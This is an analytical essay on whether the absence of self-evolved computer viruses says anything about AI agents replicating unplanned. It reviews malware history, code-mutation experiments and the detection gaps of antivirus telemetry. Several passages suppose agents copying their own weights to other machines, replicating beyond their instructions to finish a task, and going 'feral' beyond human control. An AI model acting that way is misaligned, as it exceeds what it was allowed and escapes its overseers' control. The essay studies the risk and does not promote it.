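# What the absence of wild-evolved malware implies about unplanned replication among AI agents

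## What counts as an unplanned replicator, and what the malware record shows

Computer viruses and worms are programs that copy themselves and spread from file to file or from one computer to the next. They are a kind of malware, which is software that people write to damage or misuse other people's machines. The first ones circulated in the early 1980s. In the forty-odd years since, nobody has documented a virus or worm that arose without an author, or one that a long run of accidental changes turned into something its author never wrote.

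That record is the starting point for an argument about AI agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools, memory and instructions so that they can act on computers. They can open files, run commands and use a network, so some of them could in principle copy themselves. Those who think agents are unlikely to do this unasked can point out that billions of computers have run faulty and half-corrupted software for decades, and no self-copying program is known to have arisen from it unaided. So, they argue, there seems little reason to expect one from AI agents.

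The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a similar argument in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which also ran in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He calls computer viruses the closest analogue to "feral" AIs, meaning AIs that reproduce without human control. In a reply to a reader, he describes viruses and worms as a "decades-long natural experiment" in self-propagating software, which has neither taken over the internet nor brought down civilisation. His conclusion is narrower than the argument above. He finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, through an accidental release or because somebody wants it, and he uses the malware record to predict a lasting arms race rather than a catastrophe. Using the same record to claim that unplanned replication will not start at all requires more argument, beginning with a precise account of what has not happened.

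### Planned and unplanned replicators

Eugene Spafford's *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (1994) describes a virus as a segment of machine code, typically 200 to 4,000 bytes long, that copies itself or a modified version of itself into larger "host" programs when it runs. A worm runs independently, without a host, and travels between machines over network connections. Worms need not be malicious. The first worms, which John Shoch and Jon Hupp of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto described in 1982, delivered mail and reclaimed file space on workstations.

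A replicator is anything that causes copies of itself to be made, with the copies able to do the same. A document that a person duplicates is not a replicator, because the person causes the copying, and neither is a program whose copies cannot copy themselves. Likewise, an AI model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, do not become a replicator when a million people download them. An agent that copies its own weights to another machine and starts them there is a replicator if the new instance can do the same. So is a passage of text, if agents that read it pass it on to other agents that do likewise.

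Spafford doubted that a computer virus reproduces at all, since the computer does the copying. If a virus counts as self-reproducing, he argued, so do the blueprints of a photocopier, because somebody could build the machine from them and use it to copy them. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, replies that no known organism meets a stricter standard either, because biological viruses borrow a host's entire machinery and humans need a mate and a supply of amino acids. The practical question about uncontrolled copying is whether it continues without a person deciding on each copy, and with computer viruses it plainly does.

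Replication is unplanned when no person designed it or gave an instruction for it. The Internet Worm of November 1988 ran out of control on thousands of machines, but its replication was planned because somebody had written it to spread. A worm that leaked from a laboratory would be a planned replicator, even if its release was unplanned. The program in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* was also planned, since researchers made it to show that malware driven by AI models could attack and move between devices. Agents add a case that was rare with ordinary software. An agent may copy itself to finish a task when its instructions don't mention copying. No person designed or requested that copying, so it counts as unplanned even if the agent did it deliberately.

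### Origin, variation and evolution

People use the word "emergent" for three quite different events.

Spontaneous origin means that a replicator arises from software that did not replicate before. This has happened in the laboratory. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with random 32-byte programs in the machine language of the Z80 processor and let them mutate and interact in pairs. Self-replicating programs appeared although nobody had supplied one. However, the experimenters had set up an environment in which this could happen, and 32 bytes is far shorter than a typical virus, which also has to work on a real operating system.

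An accidental variant is a copy of a designed replicator that was changed by error or chance and still replicates. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) mentions a corrupted copy of the Windows virus CIH that kept replicating because the damage was in code it did not need.

Cumulative evolution is a series of accidental changes, each kept because it helps the replicator spread. The standard software example is Tierra, a closed digital world that the biologist Thomas Ray introduced in the early 1990s. Its self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time over many generations without human selection. Boudry recounts that parasitic programs evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites.

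Cumulative evolution requires the three conditions of natural selection: replication, variation that copies inherit, and differences in how successfully the variants reproduce. Viruses and worms replicate by definition, and antivirus software largely supplies the third condition by removing some programs and missing others. The missing condition is useful variation. The 2011 preprint *Imitation of Life* describes the natural rate of copying mistakes in computers as negligible. Many viruses do alter their code with every copy, to defeat scanners that search for a fixed pattern, but Iliopoulos and colleagues point out that the function stays the same. Once defenders recognise the behaviour, all the copies are equally exposed, so selection cannot favour any of them.

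Some ways of copying an AI system have the same limitation. Hintze notes that copying a weights file is exact, so an agent that replicated this way would not evolve. He also tested a less exact method, in which a small language model writes out the program that trains its successor. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring programs were exact copies, and every error in the others was fatal. When he padded the program with comments, which the computer ignores, one error in a comment survived. All 20 of that mutant's offspring inherited it, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

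These distinctions matter because the argument's premise and conclusion concern different events. An agent that copies itself for the first time without instruction is a case of spontaneous origin, which requires no evolution. The absence of evolved viruses is therefore weak evidence about whether agents will start replicating. It is more relevant to whether replicating agents would become harder to remove over generations. The relevant evidence about spontaneous origin is that no ordinary program is known to have turned into a virus.

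### What researchers found in the wild

By 1993, seven years after the Brain virus first infected MS-DOS computers, several thousand viruses were known. Spafford concluded that none of them evolved in the usual sense. Some IBM PC viruses existed in more than a dozen variants, a few of which differed by only two or three instructions. Programmers appeared to have made the changes to get past antivirus software or cause a different kind of damage. Spafford knew of one odd case, in which two strains of a Macintosh virus combined into infections unlike either parent, but these usually could not replicate.

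Iliopoulos and colleagues had far more malware to look back on. Their paper goes back to the 2008 conference of Virus Bulletin, a trade publication of the antivirus industry, and one of the three, Péter Ször, worked at the antivirus company Symantec. They put the number of new malicious programs in 2007 alone at over 700,000, and wrote that, as far as they knew, humans had engineered all the new viruses. They added that self-evolving malware "has yet to appear", apart from a hint and some failed attempts. "All" is slightly too strong, because they also list corrupted viruses that went on replicating. The record contains accidental variants but no known spontaneous origin or cumulative evolution.

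In an undated set of slides, *The Evolution Theory of Malware and Our Thought*, Seak presents the view of the Chinese antivirus firm Antiy Labs that malware has no tendency to evolve by itself. Seak attributes the variants to people, citing the Rbot family, which acquired an exceptional number of them because its code had become public, as one would expect if programmers were modifying it.

These are the judgements of people who knew the field well. But none of the three describes checking a collection of samples to establish where each came from, so the claim needs the qualifier "as far as we know".

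No case of malware evolving in the wild had been documented up to 2026, although a few items might seem to be exceptions. *Flibi night* (Ferrie, 2011) analyses W32/Flibi, a virus designed to evolve new behaviours and so escape detection, but its author's intention is not evidence that it succeeded. Boudry's reply to his reader describes viruses as "constantly mutating" but names no instance, and his earlier essay *The Selfish Machine* treats computer viruses as a marginal example of natural selection because they often do not mutate. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about evolvable AI. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they claim that such systems may soon emerge, which is a forecast rather than a documented case.

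In a looser sense, malware has evolved all along through its arms race with antivirus programs. A mid-1990s *Wired* article, kept in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet, said that viruses in the wild had never been known to evolve, but asked whether this arms race should count. People made the changes on both sides, so the race doesn't show what software does unaided.

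### The expectation that evolution would come

Some researchers had thought evolving viruses were a serious prospect. Paul-Michael Agapow published the chapter *Computer viruses: The inevitability of evolution?* in 1993, and Hofmeyr, of the security firm Sana Security, published the commentary *Evolving viruses* in 2005. Iliopoulos and colleagues cite both as forerunners, Agapow's for its account of how evolving malware might emerge and Hofmeyr's for its emphasis on the outcome.

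The standard objection to computer viruses evolving was that programs are brittle, meaning that a random change will almost certainly break them. In *Computational brittleness and the evolution of computer viruses*, Agapow (1996) compared sequences from working programs and concluded that programs are far less brittle than people had supposed. He still thought a virus was unlikely to evolve from nothing (spontaneous origin), but he considered it feasible for existing viruses to evolve, which covers both accidental variants and cumulative evolution.

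Iliopoulos and colleagues argued that malware could evolve because it reproduces so quickly. In a well-known laboratory experiment, one strain of the bacterium *E. coli* acquired the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations, and a computer virus could pass through that many in weeks. They concluded that complex adaptation should be expected if somebody built malware that many random changes would not break. No wild-evolved malware has been reported in the eighteen years since, which is evidence that ordinary viruses do not evolve easily. It is weaker evidence about malware designed to evolve, because criminals have little use for a program that may stop doing what they built it to do.

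### From opportunity to record

An unplanned replicator must pass through four stages to enter the record. First, there must be an opportunity for one to arise, such as a worm making a faulty copy of itself or an agent working with access to its own files. The working fraction, *w*, is the share of opportunities that produce a working replicator. Each such occurrence is an origin event, even if the replicator does not spread. The establishment probability, *s*, is the chance that the new replicator's line then survives its first generations and spreads. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that somebody then finds it and recognises that no person planned it. The expected number of recorded cases is the number of opportunities multiplied by *w*, *s* and *d*.

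Because the quantities multiply, a low value for any one of them can leave the record empty. The record would look the same whether random faults had never produced a working replicator or had produced one every month that nobody recognized. Such a replicator might fill a disk, crash the machine and disappear when the owner reinstalls the system, or it might reach an antivirus laboratory where an analyst takes it for a clumsy beginner's work.

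The two cases would support different forecasts for AI agents. If random faults never produce a replicator, that is probably because of how programs break when they change by chance, and one would have to ask whether an agent's actions break in the same way. If replicators do arise but die out or go unrecognised, the absence of recorded cases is much less reassuring, because an agent might be better than a corrupted program at surviving early on. Accidental variants have shown that something unplanned can pass through all four stages, but they descended from programs that already spread, an advantage that a spontaneous replicator would lack.

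## Why copying errors rarely produced working malware, and when they did

A copying error produces a new replicator only if the damaged copy still runs and still copies itself. Damaged copies of most early viruses seldom did, because those viruses consisted of machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out directly, and machine code usually stops working when it changes at random. The viruses that spread through Word documents in the 1990s tolerated damage much better, and they changed by accident many times.

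### Why machine code breaks

In *Mushy Mutating Macros*, the antivirus researcher Dave Chess compares a machine-code virus to an eggshell, which hardly bends under light pressure and cracks under anything stronger, whereas a lump of clay dents but keeps its general shape. Machine-code viruses are small and compact, so nearly every byte is needed. A copying error therefore usually leaves something that no longer spreads, and such a virus can become common only if it copies itself almost perfectly almost every time.

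The x86 processors used in most personal computers add to the problem. *Taking the redpill* (Sperl, 2010) gives several reasons why x86 code tolerates change badly: the instruction set is very large, each instruction is bound up with the data it works on, instructions vary in length, and nothing marks where one ends. One wrong byte can make the processor misjudge an instruction's length and start reading the next one in the wrong place, much as one wrong letter in a sentence printed without spaces can shift the word boundaries after it.

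The neutral fraction, the share of random changes that leave a program working as well as before, is a measure of brittleness. Iliopoulos and colleagues gave it as "fractions of a percent" for x86 code. They wrote that between 10% and 40% of changes should be neutral for evolution to work well, a range that includes biological proteins. Useful changes are rare, and a line of programs that can undergo harmless changes gets many more chances to acquire a useful one before a fatal change ends it. They concluded that random changes to machine code would almost never lead to new functions.

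Both figures are secondhand. They come from a 2002 paper by Charles Ofria, Christoph Adami and Travis Collier on the design of computer languages for evolving programs, so the x86 figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

The neutral fraction strongly affects how many copies work and how many of those are variants. Suppose a virus makes two random changes per copy on average, and the changes fall independently, so some copies have none and others have four or five. About 13.5% of copies (e^−2) are then unchanged, whatever language the virus is written in. A changed copy works only if all its changes are neutral. The share of all copies that work is therefore e^(−2 × (1 − neutral fraction)), and the share of working copies that are variants is 1 − e^(−2 × neutral fraction).

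For a brittle virus with a neutral fraction of 0.5%, 13.7% of copies work, and about 1% of those are variants. For a tolerant virus with a neutral fraction of 30%, 24.7% of copies work, and about 45% of those are variants. A thousand copies therefore include one or two working variants of the brittle virus, or about 111 of the tolerant one. After ten rounds of such copying, if variants spread as well as originals, about a tenth of the brittle virus's surviving copies have changed, compared with more than 99% of the tolerant virus's.

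Ordinary viruses averaged far fewer than two changes per copy. When errors are rare, the share of working copies that are variants is roughly the average number of errors per copy multiplied by the neutral fraction. At one error in every hundred copies, the brittle virus would produce one variant per 20,000 working copies and the tolerant virus about one per 330. Accidental variants therefore need both copying errors and a program that can survive them, and machine-code viruses had few errors and seldom survived them.

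### Languages built to tolerate change

Researchers who wanted programs to evolve found early on that random changes usually broke the programs, and they designed around the problem. Sperl's short history begins with CoreWorld, which Steen Rasmussen created in 1990. Its programs shared a simulated computer and used a language of ten instructions, and Rasmussen made the copying instruction err at random. Nearly all the errors were fatal, because each instruction contained two memory addresses and a random change to an instruction or an address rarely left a meaningful combination. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) add in *Computational Life* that when the CoreWorld researchers introduced a fairly complex working replicator, mutations from its own copying eventually drove it extinct.

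Thomas Ray built Tierra to avoid this. A Tierran program jumps by searching nearby code for a matching pattern instead of using a numbered address, so a jump can still find its target after other code has shifted. Avida, which Adami developed in 1994, went further by separating instructions completely from the data they act on. The 2002 paper by Ofria, Adami and Collier compared three languages of this general type. The language with the fullest separation and only 28 instructions was the most robust and reached the highest fitness, while the one with data built into its instructions did worst. The neutral fraction therefore depends partly on the language's design, and the designers of x86 had no reason to make it high.

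Tierra and Avida both started from a self-copying program that a person had written. They show that a replicator that tolerates copying errors can evolve once it exists, but they give no evidence about whether one can arise spontaneously.

*Computational Life* addressed that question with a simulated "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programs were in a very simple language in which only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. At each step the computer joined two programs end to end, ran the result, and cut it in half again. The programs had no goal and no score. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

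*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Google team, reports how rare self-replicating programs are. Its test runs a candidate repeatedly next to random noise and checks whether it reliably reproduces itself. About one in 29 million random 64-byte programs passed. Drawing the bytes from a mixture richer in instructions, with one helpful extra value, raised the rate to about one in 94,000.

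The 2024 paper attributed most of the replicators to programs modifying themselves and one another. Knierim and colleagues found that suitably tuned random mutation produces replicators at least as fast, and that interaction is what lets them spread.

In one measurement of spontaneous origin, one in 29 million candidates worked, a high enough fraction for an ordinary computer to find a working replicator quickly. But the setting was very easy, because a replicator there only has to fill the 64 bytes next to it. It does not have to find a file, get permission to write to it, or get the operating system to run the result.

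Replicators did not arise from random code in every language that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the shortest replicator they could write by hand took 60 bytes. In a variant they devised, 25 bytes sufficed. Hand-written replicators quickly and often took over soups in both languages, but none arose on their own after billions of executions. The researchers suspect that the length of the shortest possible replicator matters a great deal, though probably not alone, and real computer viruses are far longer than these hand-written replicators.

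The same paper gives a reason to doubt that machine code itself is to blame. Replicators also arose from random programs in the machine code of the Z80 and the 8080, two real processors from the 1970s. The researchers emulated the processors in software, and in the Z80 experiment they made memory addresses wrap around, so that a program reaching outside its space landed back inside it. On an ordinary computer, such an access often ends the program.

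Cicala and colleagues, who experimented with 32-byte Z80 programs, found that brittleness also differed between replicators in the same language. The first to appear copied themselves with a long chain of paired instructions that filled the whole program, which left no room for a harmless change. Later replicators needed only a few bytes because they used a single instruction that copies a block of memory. When the researchers changed one, four or eight bytes in a hundred programs of each type, the compact replicators kept copying without error significantly more often. They also displaced the earlier type over time, even without any reward for doing useful work. How easily a replicator breaks therefore depends on its language, how much of its length it needs for copying, and what surrounds it.

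### Measurements on x86 programs

Sperl tried to measure how well real x86 code tolerates mutation. He used a 2005 program called *Gloeobacter violaceus*, which copied itself within one folder and randomly changed its own code as it did. After several hundred generations, he examined 2,500 files and counted the mutations that appeared in more than 50 of them.

His method compared mutations in working code with mutations in filler, the unused bytes that pad out a program file. Changes to filler do no harm, so their density shows how many mutations occurred, and the lower density in working code shows how many were fatal. Filler contained 0.127 mutations per byte and x86 code only 0.015. Dividing the code's density by the filler's gives a neutral fraction, the share of mutations that do no harm, of 11.5%.

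He repeated the exercise with a program in his own language, which he had designed along the lines of Tierra and Avida to tolerate change and which was translated into x86 code as it ran. He reported 42.4% for that program, but the calculation seems to contain an error. It uses a filler density of 0.092, while his own count gives 0.062, which would make the result about 62%. With either figure, the tolerant language is roughly four or five times as robust.

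The 11.5% for ordinary x86 code is far above "fractions of a percent". In the worked example, it would raise the share of variants among working copies from 1% to about 20%. But the estimate rests on ten mutations in 683 bytes, and Sperl warned of "low statistics". A program that only has to copy itself within a folder also has fewer functions that a mutation could break than a virus that must infect other files.

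*Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2012) presents a stronger challenge to the idea that programs are brittle. The researchers made random edits to 22 programs, including 14 established software projects, and ran each program's own tests. On average, 36.8% of the edited versions still passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. The results showed no systematic difference between source code and assembly code, the symbolic form of machine instructions.

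Weak tests could explain such a result by passing damaged programs, so the researchers edited only code that the tests exercised and included four sorting programs whose tests covered every instruction. Those four programs still averaged 26.7%. The researchers also inspected 35 surviving variants of one sorting program by hand and found them all correct. The most common differences were in the spacing of the output and in internal values that did not affect the result.

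This agrees with Agapow's comparison of working programs, which also found them less brittle than people had supposed. But it doesn't follow that viruses could easily survive copying errors, because Schulte and colleagues copied, deleted or swapped whole statements or instructions. Every piece of the edited program was therefore still legal code, whereas a copying error that flips a bit or overwrites a run of bytes can land in the middle of an instruction. Schulte's result shows that functions can often survive a rearrangement of their parts, which is closer to what happens when a macro goes missing from a document than when a byte changes in a machine-code virus.

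The researchers also made 250 successive neutral edits to a small sorting program, and the variants became more tolerant of further edits as the changes accumulated. In another experiment, they planted a bug in each of 11 programs and produced 5,000 neutral variants of each. For eight of the programs, at least one variant happened to fix the bug, so a stock of harmless variation can contain something useful. But the researchers used tests to discard every broken variant without affecting the survivors, whereas each broken copy of a virus in the wild is one that will not spread.

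### Viruses and programs that mutated on purpose

If ordinary copying produces too few errors, a programmer can add them. W32/Flibi, which appeared in 2010–11, is the clearest example in malware. It used a language of the same tolerant type as Sperl's. *Imitation of Life*, Sperl's follow-up paper, notes that Peter Ferrie had analysed the language and a demonstration program.

According to Ferrie, each byte of a new Flibi copy had a 0.02% chance of having one bit flipped, or two flips per copy on average in a file of 10,000 bytes. There was a 0.003% chance that two neighbouring four-byte blocks would swap. On each run, the virus also had a 20% chance of deleting between one and 32 bytes of the copy.

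Ferrie judged that these mutations were often lethal. The tolerant language protected the virus's instructions but not the file's header, which the operating system reads before it will run the program. He also expected deletions to shrink the virus over time until it did little more than copy itself. He thought good generic detection could wipe it out before it changed beyond recognition. He based these predictions on reading the code and did not follow a population of Flibi over many generations.

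*Imitation of Life* describes how Sperl followed populations of a 20,480-byte test program on his own machine. Each program made three offspring, and the population died out when the mutation rate rose above a threshold. That threshold lay between one changed bit per 11,003 bytes and one per 9,001, or about two changes per copy. This allows a rough check on his earlier figures. With three offspring each, a population holds its numbers if one copy in three works, which at two changes per copy requires about 45% of changes to be neutral. The tolerant language therefore does seem to have tolerated mutations, though the file's unused bytes may account for part of the 45%.

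In Sperl's first long run, in 2010, every file was identical after several hundred generations. A mutation had disabled the routine that made mutations, and because the resulting copies no longer produced damaged offspring, they crowded out all the others. Sperl had to add a separate program that deleted clones before he could continue. Ordinary viruses already copy accurately, and this result suggests that a virus that began to copy badly would be outcompeted by relatives that still copied well.

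With the clone-deleting program running, the population changed steadily. A sample of 100 descendants differed from the original by an average of 192 mutations, after what Sperl guessed were 400 to 600 generations. Many of these mutations were in parts of the file that did nothing. His one example of a mutation that changed behaviour allowed three punctuation marks in the random names of new files. He reported no new ability, and he listed whether such a program could acquire one as the most important open question.

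### Accidental variants in the wild

Machine-code viruses occasionally survived damage. Chess mentions Frodo, which had a bug that sometimes corrupted a small part of its own code. The damage was in the payload, the part of a virus that does something other than spread. Frodo's payload seldom ran, so the virus kept spreading, and when the payload did run, it just froze the computer. The corrupted copy of CIH that Iliopoulos and colleagues describe survived for a similar reason, and most scanners then in use also failed to detect it.

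Macro viruses survived damage far more often than machine-code viruses. A macro is a small program stored inside a document, which an application such as Microsoft Word runs to automate a task. Chess, writing when macro viruses were the fastest-growing and most widespread type, called them "mushy", in contrast to brittle machine-code viruses. Macro languages contain much that is not essential, such as comments. Many macro viruses consisted of several macros, not all of which were needed for spreading, and some held more than one copy of the spreading code under different names. Someone writing machine-code viruses would have thought this wasteful, but it meant that a macro virus could survive damage to one of its macros.

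Chess counted over 70 variants of the NPAD virus, virtually all of them produced by simple corruption. NPAD had about 100 lines of code, and roughly half of them belonged to a payload that rarely ran, so random corruption had a good chance of landing where it wouldn't break the virus.

Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a larger case, in which a bug in Word corrupted macro viruses and created thousands of variants. The original viruses often contained instructions to continue after an error, so Word skipped the damaged lines. A variant could survive as long as the one command that copied it was intact. How antivirus companies sorted and named these variants affects whether anyone would have recognised a stranger one.

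Macro viruses could also lose or gain whole macros. DZT consisted of two, and if a system error or an incomplete clean-up removed one, the other could still spread as a working virus. The surviving macro might then pick up a harmless macro with the same name as the missing one and carry it from machine to machine, which antivirus researchers called "snatching". Sometimes the snatched macro came from another virus. Some variants of Showoff, for example, contained a macro from a virus called Rapi.

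People contributed to some of these changes without intending to create a new virus. The Johnny virus included a macro that contained only a comment from the virus's author. A user who noticed the macro's odd name and deleted it would leave a slightly different virus that still worked.

Pinfi was a virus that infected program files, and some of those files were worms. An infected worm carried Pinfi to new machines as it spread, and Iliopoulos and colleagues report that security products did not always recognise the worm once Pinfi had infected it. The combination therefore helped both programs survive. People had written both, but their combination seems to have been an accident, and it involved neither corruption nor loss.

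### Did the language make the difference?

Machine-code viruses and macro viruses circulated in the same years, and the same antivirus industry watched for both. According to Chess, machine-code viruses hardly ever changed by accident in the field, and when they did, the change almost always broke them. Macro viruses changed often and kept spreading. This amounts to a natural experiment, and it suggests that a language that tolerates errors allowed accidental variants to appear.

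The comparison is seriously flawed because macro viruses also copied less reliably. Chess says that corruption happened to them "surprisingly often", perhaps because of a bug in the applications, and that it could affect a few bytes or an entire macro. When errors are rare, the number of variants depends on the error rate multiplied by the neutral fraction. Raising either one a hundredfold would add about the same number of variants, so the count of NPAD variants cannot separate their effects.

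Macro viruses that consisted of a single small macro generally did not survive corruption, while larger and more redundant ones often did. Both kinds ran in the same applications and faced the same faults, which suggests that the difference in survival came from how well their code tolerated errors. Sperl's comparison also supports this explanation. *Gloeobacter violaceus* was designed to make copying errors and made plenty of them, but Sperl called the attempt "not very fruitful" and blamed the brittleness of x86 code.

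The difference in error rates results partly from the difference in tolerance for errors. Chess notes that a macro virus can use a less predictable copying method and still spread, because many of its faulty copies work. A machine-code virus that copied so badly would soon disappear. The viruses that became common enough to study were therefore those that copied reliably enough to spread.

Macro viruses were stored in documents that people edited, exchanged and sometimes cleaned by hand, so they could change in more ways than program files could. The contrast with machine-code viruses rests mostly on one experienced researcher's judgement, without a comparable count of accidental variants among machine-code viruses. The comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed, but it does support the narrower claim that accidental variants became common where copies were often faulty and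 the program could survive the faults.

That weakens any general lesson from the rarity of accidental change in machine code. Such change was rare in compact programs that copied themselves accurately, but it may not be rare in a replicator that is larger or copies itself less accurately, however well AI agents turn out to tolerate copying errors.

### Useful accidents without a series

Some accidental changes seem to have helped malware. The corrupted CIH copy escaped scanners that caught the original, and infection by Pinfi could hide a worm. Each was a single advantageous step. Nobody appears to have measured whether the changed versions went on to outnumber the originals, so the advantage is inferred from what scanners missed.

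Cumulative evolution would need a series of helpful copying errors, each in a line that the previous one had already helped to spread. Chess thought this possible for macro viruses and imagined how it might begin. If a widely used scanner detected only one of DZT's two macros, the complete virus would become rarer. A copy that had lost the detected macro would then spread more successfully, until the scanner's makers updated their product.

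In another of Chess's examples, a virus gives itself away by displaying a silly message every March. On one machine, an innocent macro with the same name overwrites the part that shows the message, and the version without it lasts longer. Both examples are hypothetical and stop after one change. Chess did not expect such changes to play a dominant role, because he thought people would still write the most significant new viruses deliberately.

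Iliopoulos and colleagues, who collected the CIH, Pinfi and Word cases to argue that evolving malware was feasible, did not report a series either. They described their examples as unintended gains and asked whether such small changes could ever add up to the complexity of a biological virus. The 70 or so variants of NPAD are the closest thing to a family tree in this record. Chess attributes almost all of them to corruption, and he describes none in which one useful accident built on another.

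## Whether antivirus data would have revealed an unplanned replicator

The macro viruses that Word corrupted are on record because antivirus researchers obtained copies and saw that nobody had planned the changes. The detection probability, *d*, is therefore the chance of finding the code multiplied by the chance of then recognising its origin. If analysts obtained half of all unplanned replicators that spread and recognised one in ten of those, *d* would be 0.05. If they obtained all of them, *d* would still be only 0.1.

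### From a user's machine to a family name

Researchers learn about malware mainly from telemetry, the reports that security software sends to its maker, and from files that people submit for checking. VirusTotal, an online service, scans submitted files with up to 70 antivirus products and shares the results. In *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal*, van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues (2022) compared a year of its reports, from December 2020 to December 2021, with one large security company's telemetry from tens of millions of Windows machines. The company received data only from machines running its product. To check a file's reputation, the product sent a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, rather than the file itself.

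An unplanned replicator would first appear in antivirus data as an unfamiliar hash, and unfamiliar hashes are common. According to an earlier study that van Liebergen and colleagues cite, 94% of files in antivirus telemetry occur on only one machine, and among these, harmless files outnumber malicious ones by 80 to 1. A replicator that copied itself exactly would stand out once the same hash turned up on thousands of machines. If it changed a little each time, every copy would have its own hash and look like another rare file.

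VirusTotal would not necessarily cover the malware that the company misses. Of the files that at least one product on VirusTotal flagged, only 1.8% also appeared in the company's telemetry. The company also flagged 11.9 million files that did not appear in the year's VirusTotal reports. The researchers looked up a million of these and found that 89.1% had never reached VirusTotal. They concluded that even the largest security companies see only a small part of all malware.

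The file must next be flagged, since analysts mostly look at files that some product flags as suspicious. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Antivirus Era Is Over* (2012), antivirus products compare a program's code and activity with a database of "signatures" for known malware. An accidental variant has most of its parent's code, so the parent's signature often catches it too. A spontaneous replicator would have no malicious parent, and its code would mostly match the ordinary program it came from.

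Antivirus products do catch up with malware they miss at first. In van Liebergen and colleagues' data, about 600,000 new files passed every scanner when first submitted, and at least four products flagged them later, after a median of seven days. These figures cover only files that products eventually flagged. The researchers also identified 190,000 unflagged files that were probably malicious, because they shared a structural fingerprint with groups of mostly flagged files. That method is good at finding undetected relatives of known malware, but a spontaneous replicator would not be related to any.

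Software then sorts the flagged files into families. It compares the names that different antivirus products have given a file and picks the most likely family, which worked for 62% of new files when they were first seen. Van Liebergen and colleagues suggest using this as a filter, so that analysts can concentrate on the other 38%. But the filter would hide accidental variants of known viruses, because it sets aside files that resemble them. A spontaneous replicator would probably stay in the unnamed group, along with about 79 million other new files from that year.

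How a product recognises a family also affects the count. Chess advised antivirus makers to look for the part of a macro virus that spreads it. An accidental variant that still spreads usually has that part intact, so a product built this way reports the variant as its parent. AV-Test's 2007 conference slides, *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList*, quote the security company Fortinet as saying that one detection name could cover hundreds or even thousands of variants.

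The effect on the numbers could be large. The antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev (1999) writes in *The WildList—Still Useful?* that when Network Associates began to handle whole families of macro viruses automatically, its users' reports of those families dropped sharply, even though the viruses had not changed. Other companies, whose scanners still flagged each variant as new and asked for a sample, kept receiving many reports.

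### Damaged and unclassifiable files

Many samples don't work, and laboratories try to discard them. Marx and Dessmann reported in *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!* (2007) that the organisation behind the WildList, a register of viruses in circulation, still checked by hand that every submitted sample was working malware. They proposed automating much of this, including by using a list of known corrupted files to filter submissions at the start.

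A replicator should pass such a check if it works in the laboratory, but some accidental replicators might not work there. For example, a macro virus that depends on a macro it picked up from one company's documents may do nothing on a clean test machine. Marx and Dessmann warn that automatic tests can miss malicious behaviour when a component is absent or when the program is waiting for a particular time or event. Getting even a designed virus to replicate in the laboratory could take special expertise and sometimes extra equipment. An analyst with thousands of files to process could reasonably classify an accidental replicator that did nothing in testing as a broken file.

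Researchers apply stricter filters to the collections they study. *A characterisation of system-wide propagation in the malware landscape* (2019) examines 650 samples, ten from each of 65 families, and includes a sample only if at least 13 antivirus companies detected it and at least two placed it in the same family. These rules kept out harmless files, as intended, but they would also have excluded any replicator that the industry had not already identified, so studying such a collection can't reveal an unknown kind of malware.

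### The rules for being "in the wild"

More than 10,000 computer viruses existed by 1997, but most survived only in researchers' collections, known as zoos. *What is Wild?* (Gordon, 1997) traces the phrase "in the wild" to Chess, who used it informally in 1990 or 1991 for viruses that caused real incidents. Joe Wells, another antivirus researcher, then started the WildList to record those viruses.

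The May edition of *The WildList* (Wells, 1997) sets out its reporting rules. Participants could report a virus only after receiving a sample and positively identifying it. A virus needed reports from at least two of the 46 participants to join the main list, which then held 249 viruses. Those with a single reporter went on a supplemental list. Gordon noted that a virus could take two or three months to appear, and that two viruses could be listed as one if products gave them the same name.

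These rules suited viruses that spread from one organisation to another. According to Bontchev, macro viruses caused most infections by 1999, and many were minor variants that had arisen in the company where they were found, either because Word corrupted the virus or because a user tried and failed to disable it. A new variant usually spread fast inside the company but almost never left it, because antivirus makers could supply an update within hours. It then remained only in researchers' collections, and perhaps one or two researchers reported it. The main list of May 1997 contained two of the 70 or more NPAD variants that Chess counted, although some of the others may have appeared later.

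The specialists therefore knew about many accidental variants that the WildList did not include. A count based on the list would have been too low, but a variant's absence from the list did not mean that the variant had gone unnoticed.

The list also depended on users reporting infections, and they mostly reported the ones that caused trouble. When hardly anyone was reporting the Cascade virus and some people thought it was extinct, Alan Solomon deliberately released a version of his antivirus product that could not remove it. His company soon received many reports. Cascade had still been spreading, but the popular products had removed it so smoothly that users had no reason to report it.

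The macro virus Groov.A provides a rare measurement of how many infections went unreported. It sent a file to the server of FRISK Software International, where Bontchev worked, each time it replicated. The company received several hundred thousand of these files, at an average of five to seven per infected machine, so the virus had reached tens of thousands of machines, but only two users sent the company reports with samples.

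If the true number was 20,000 machines, there was one report for every 10,000 infections. If each infected machine independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a report, the probability that an outbreak on *N* machines produces at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*N*. This is about 1% for 100 machines, 10% for 1,000, 63% for 10,000 and over 99% for 50,000.

This is a rough guide to how the chance of finding a replicator grows with its spread. It probably understates the chance, because it counts reports to only one company and infected users could also write to others. With ten companies in the same position, an outbreak of 1,000 machines would have about a 63% chance of being reported to at least one. Even then, most replicators that reached only a hundred machines would go unreported.

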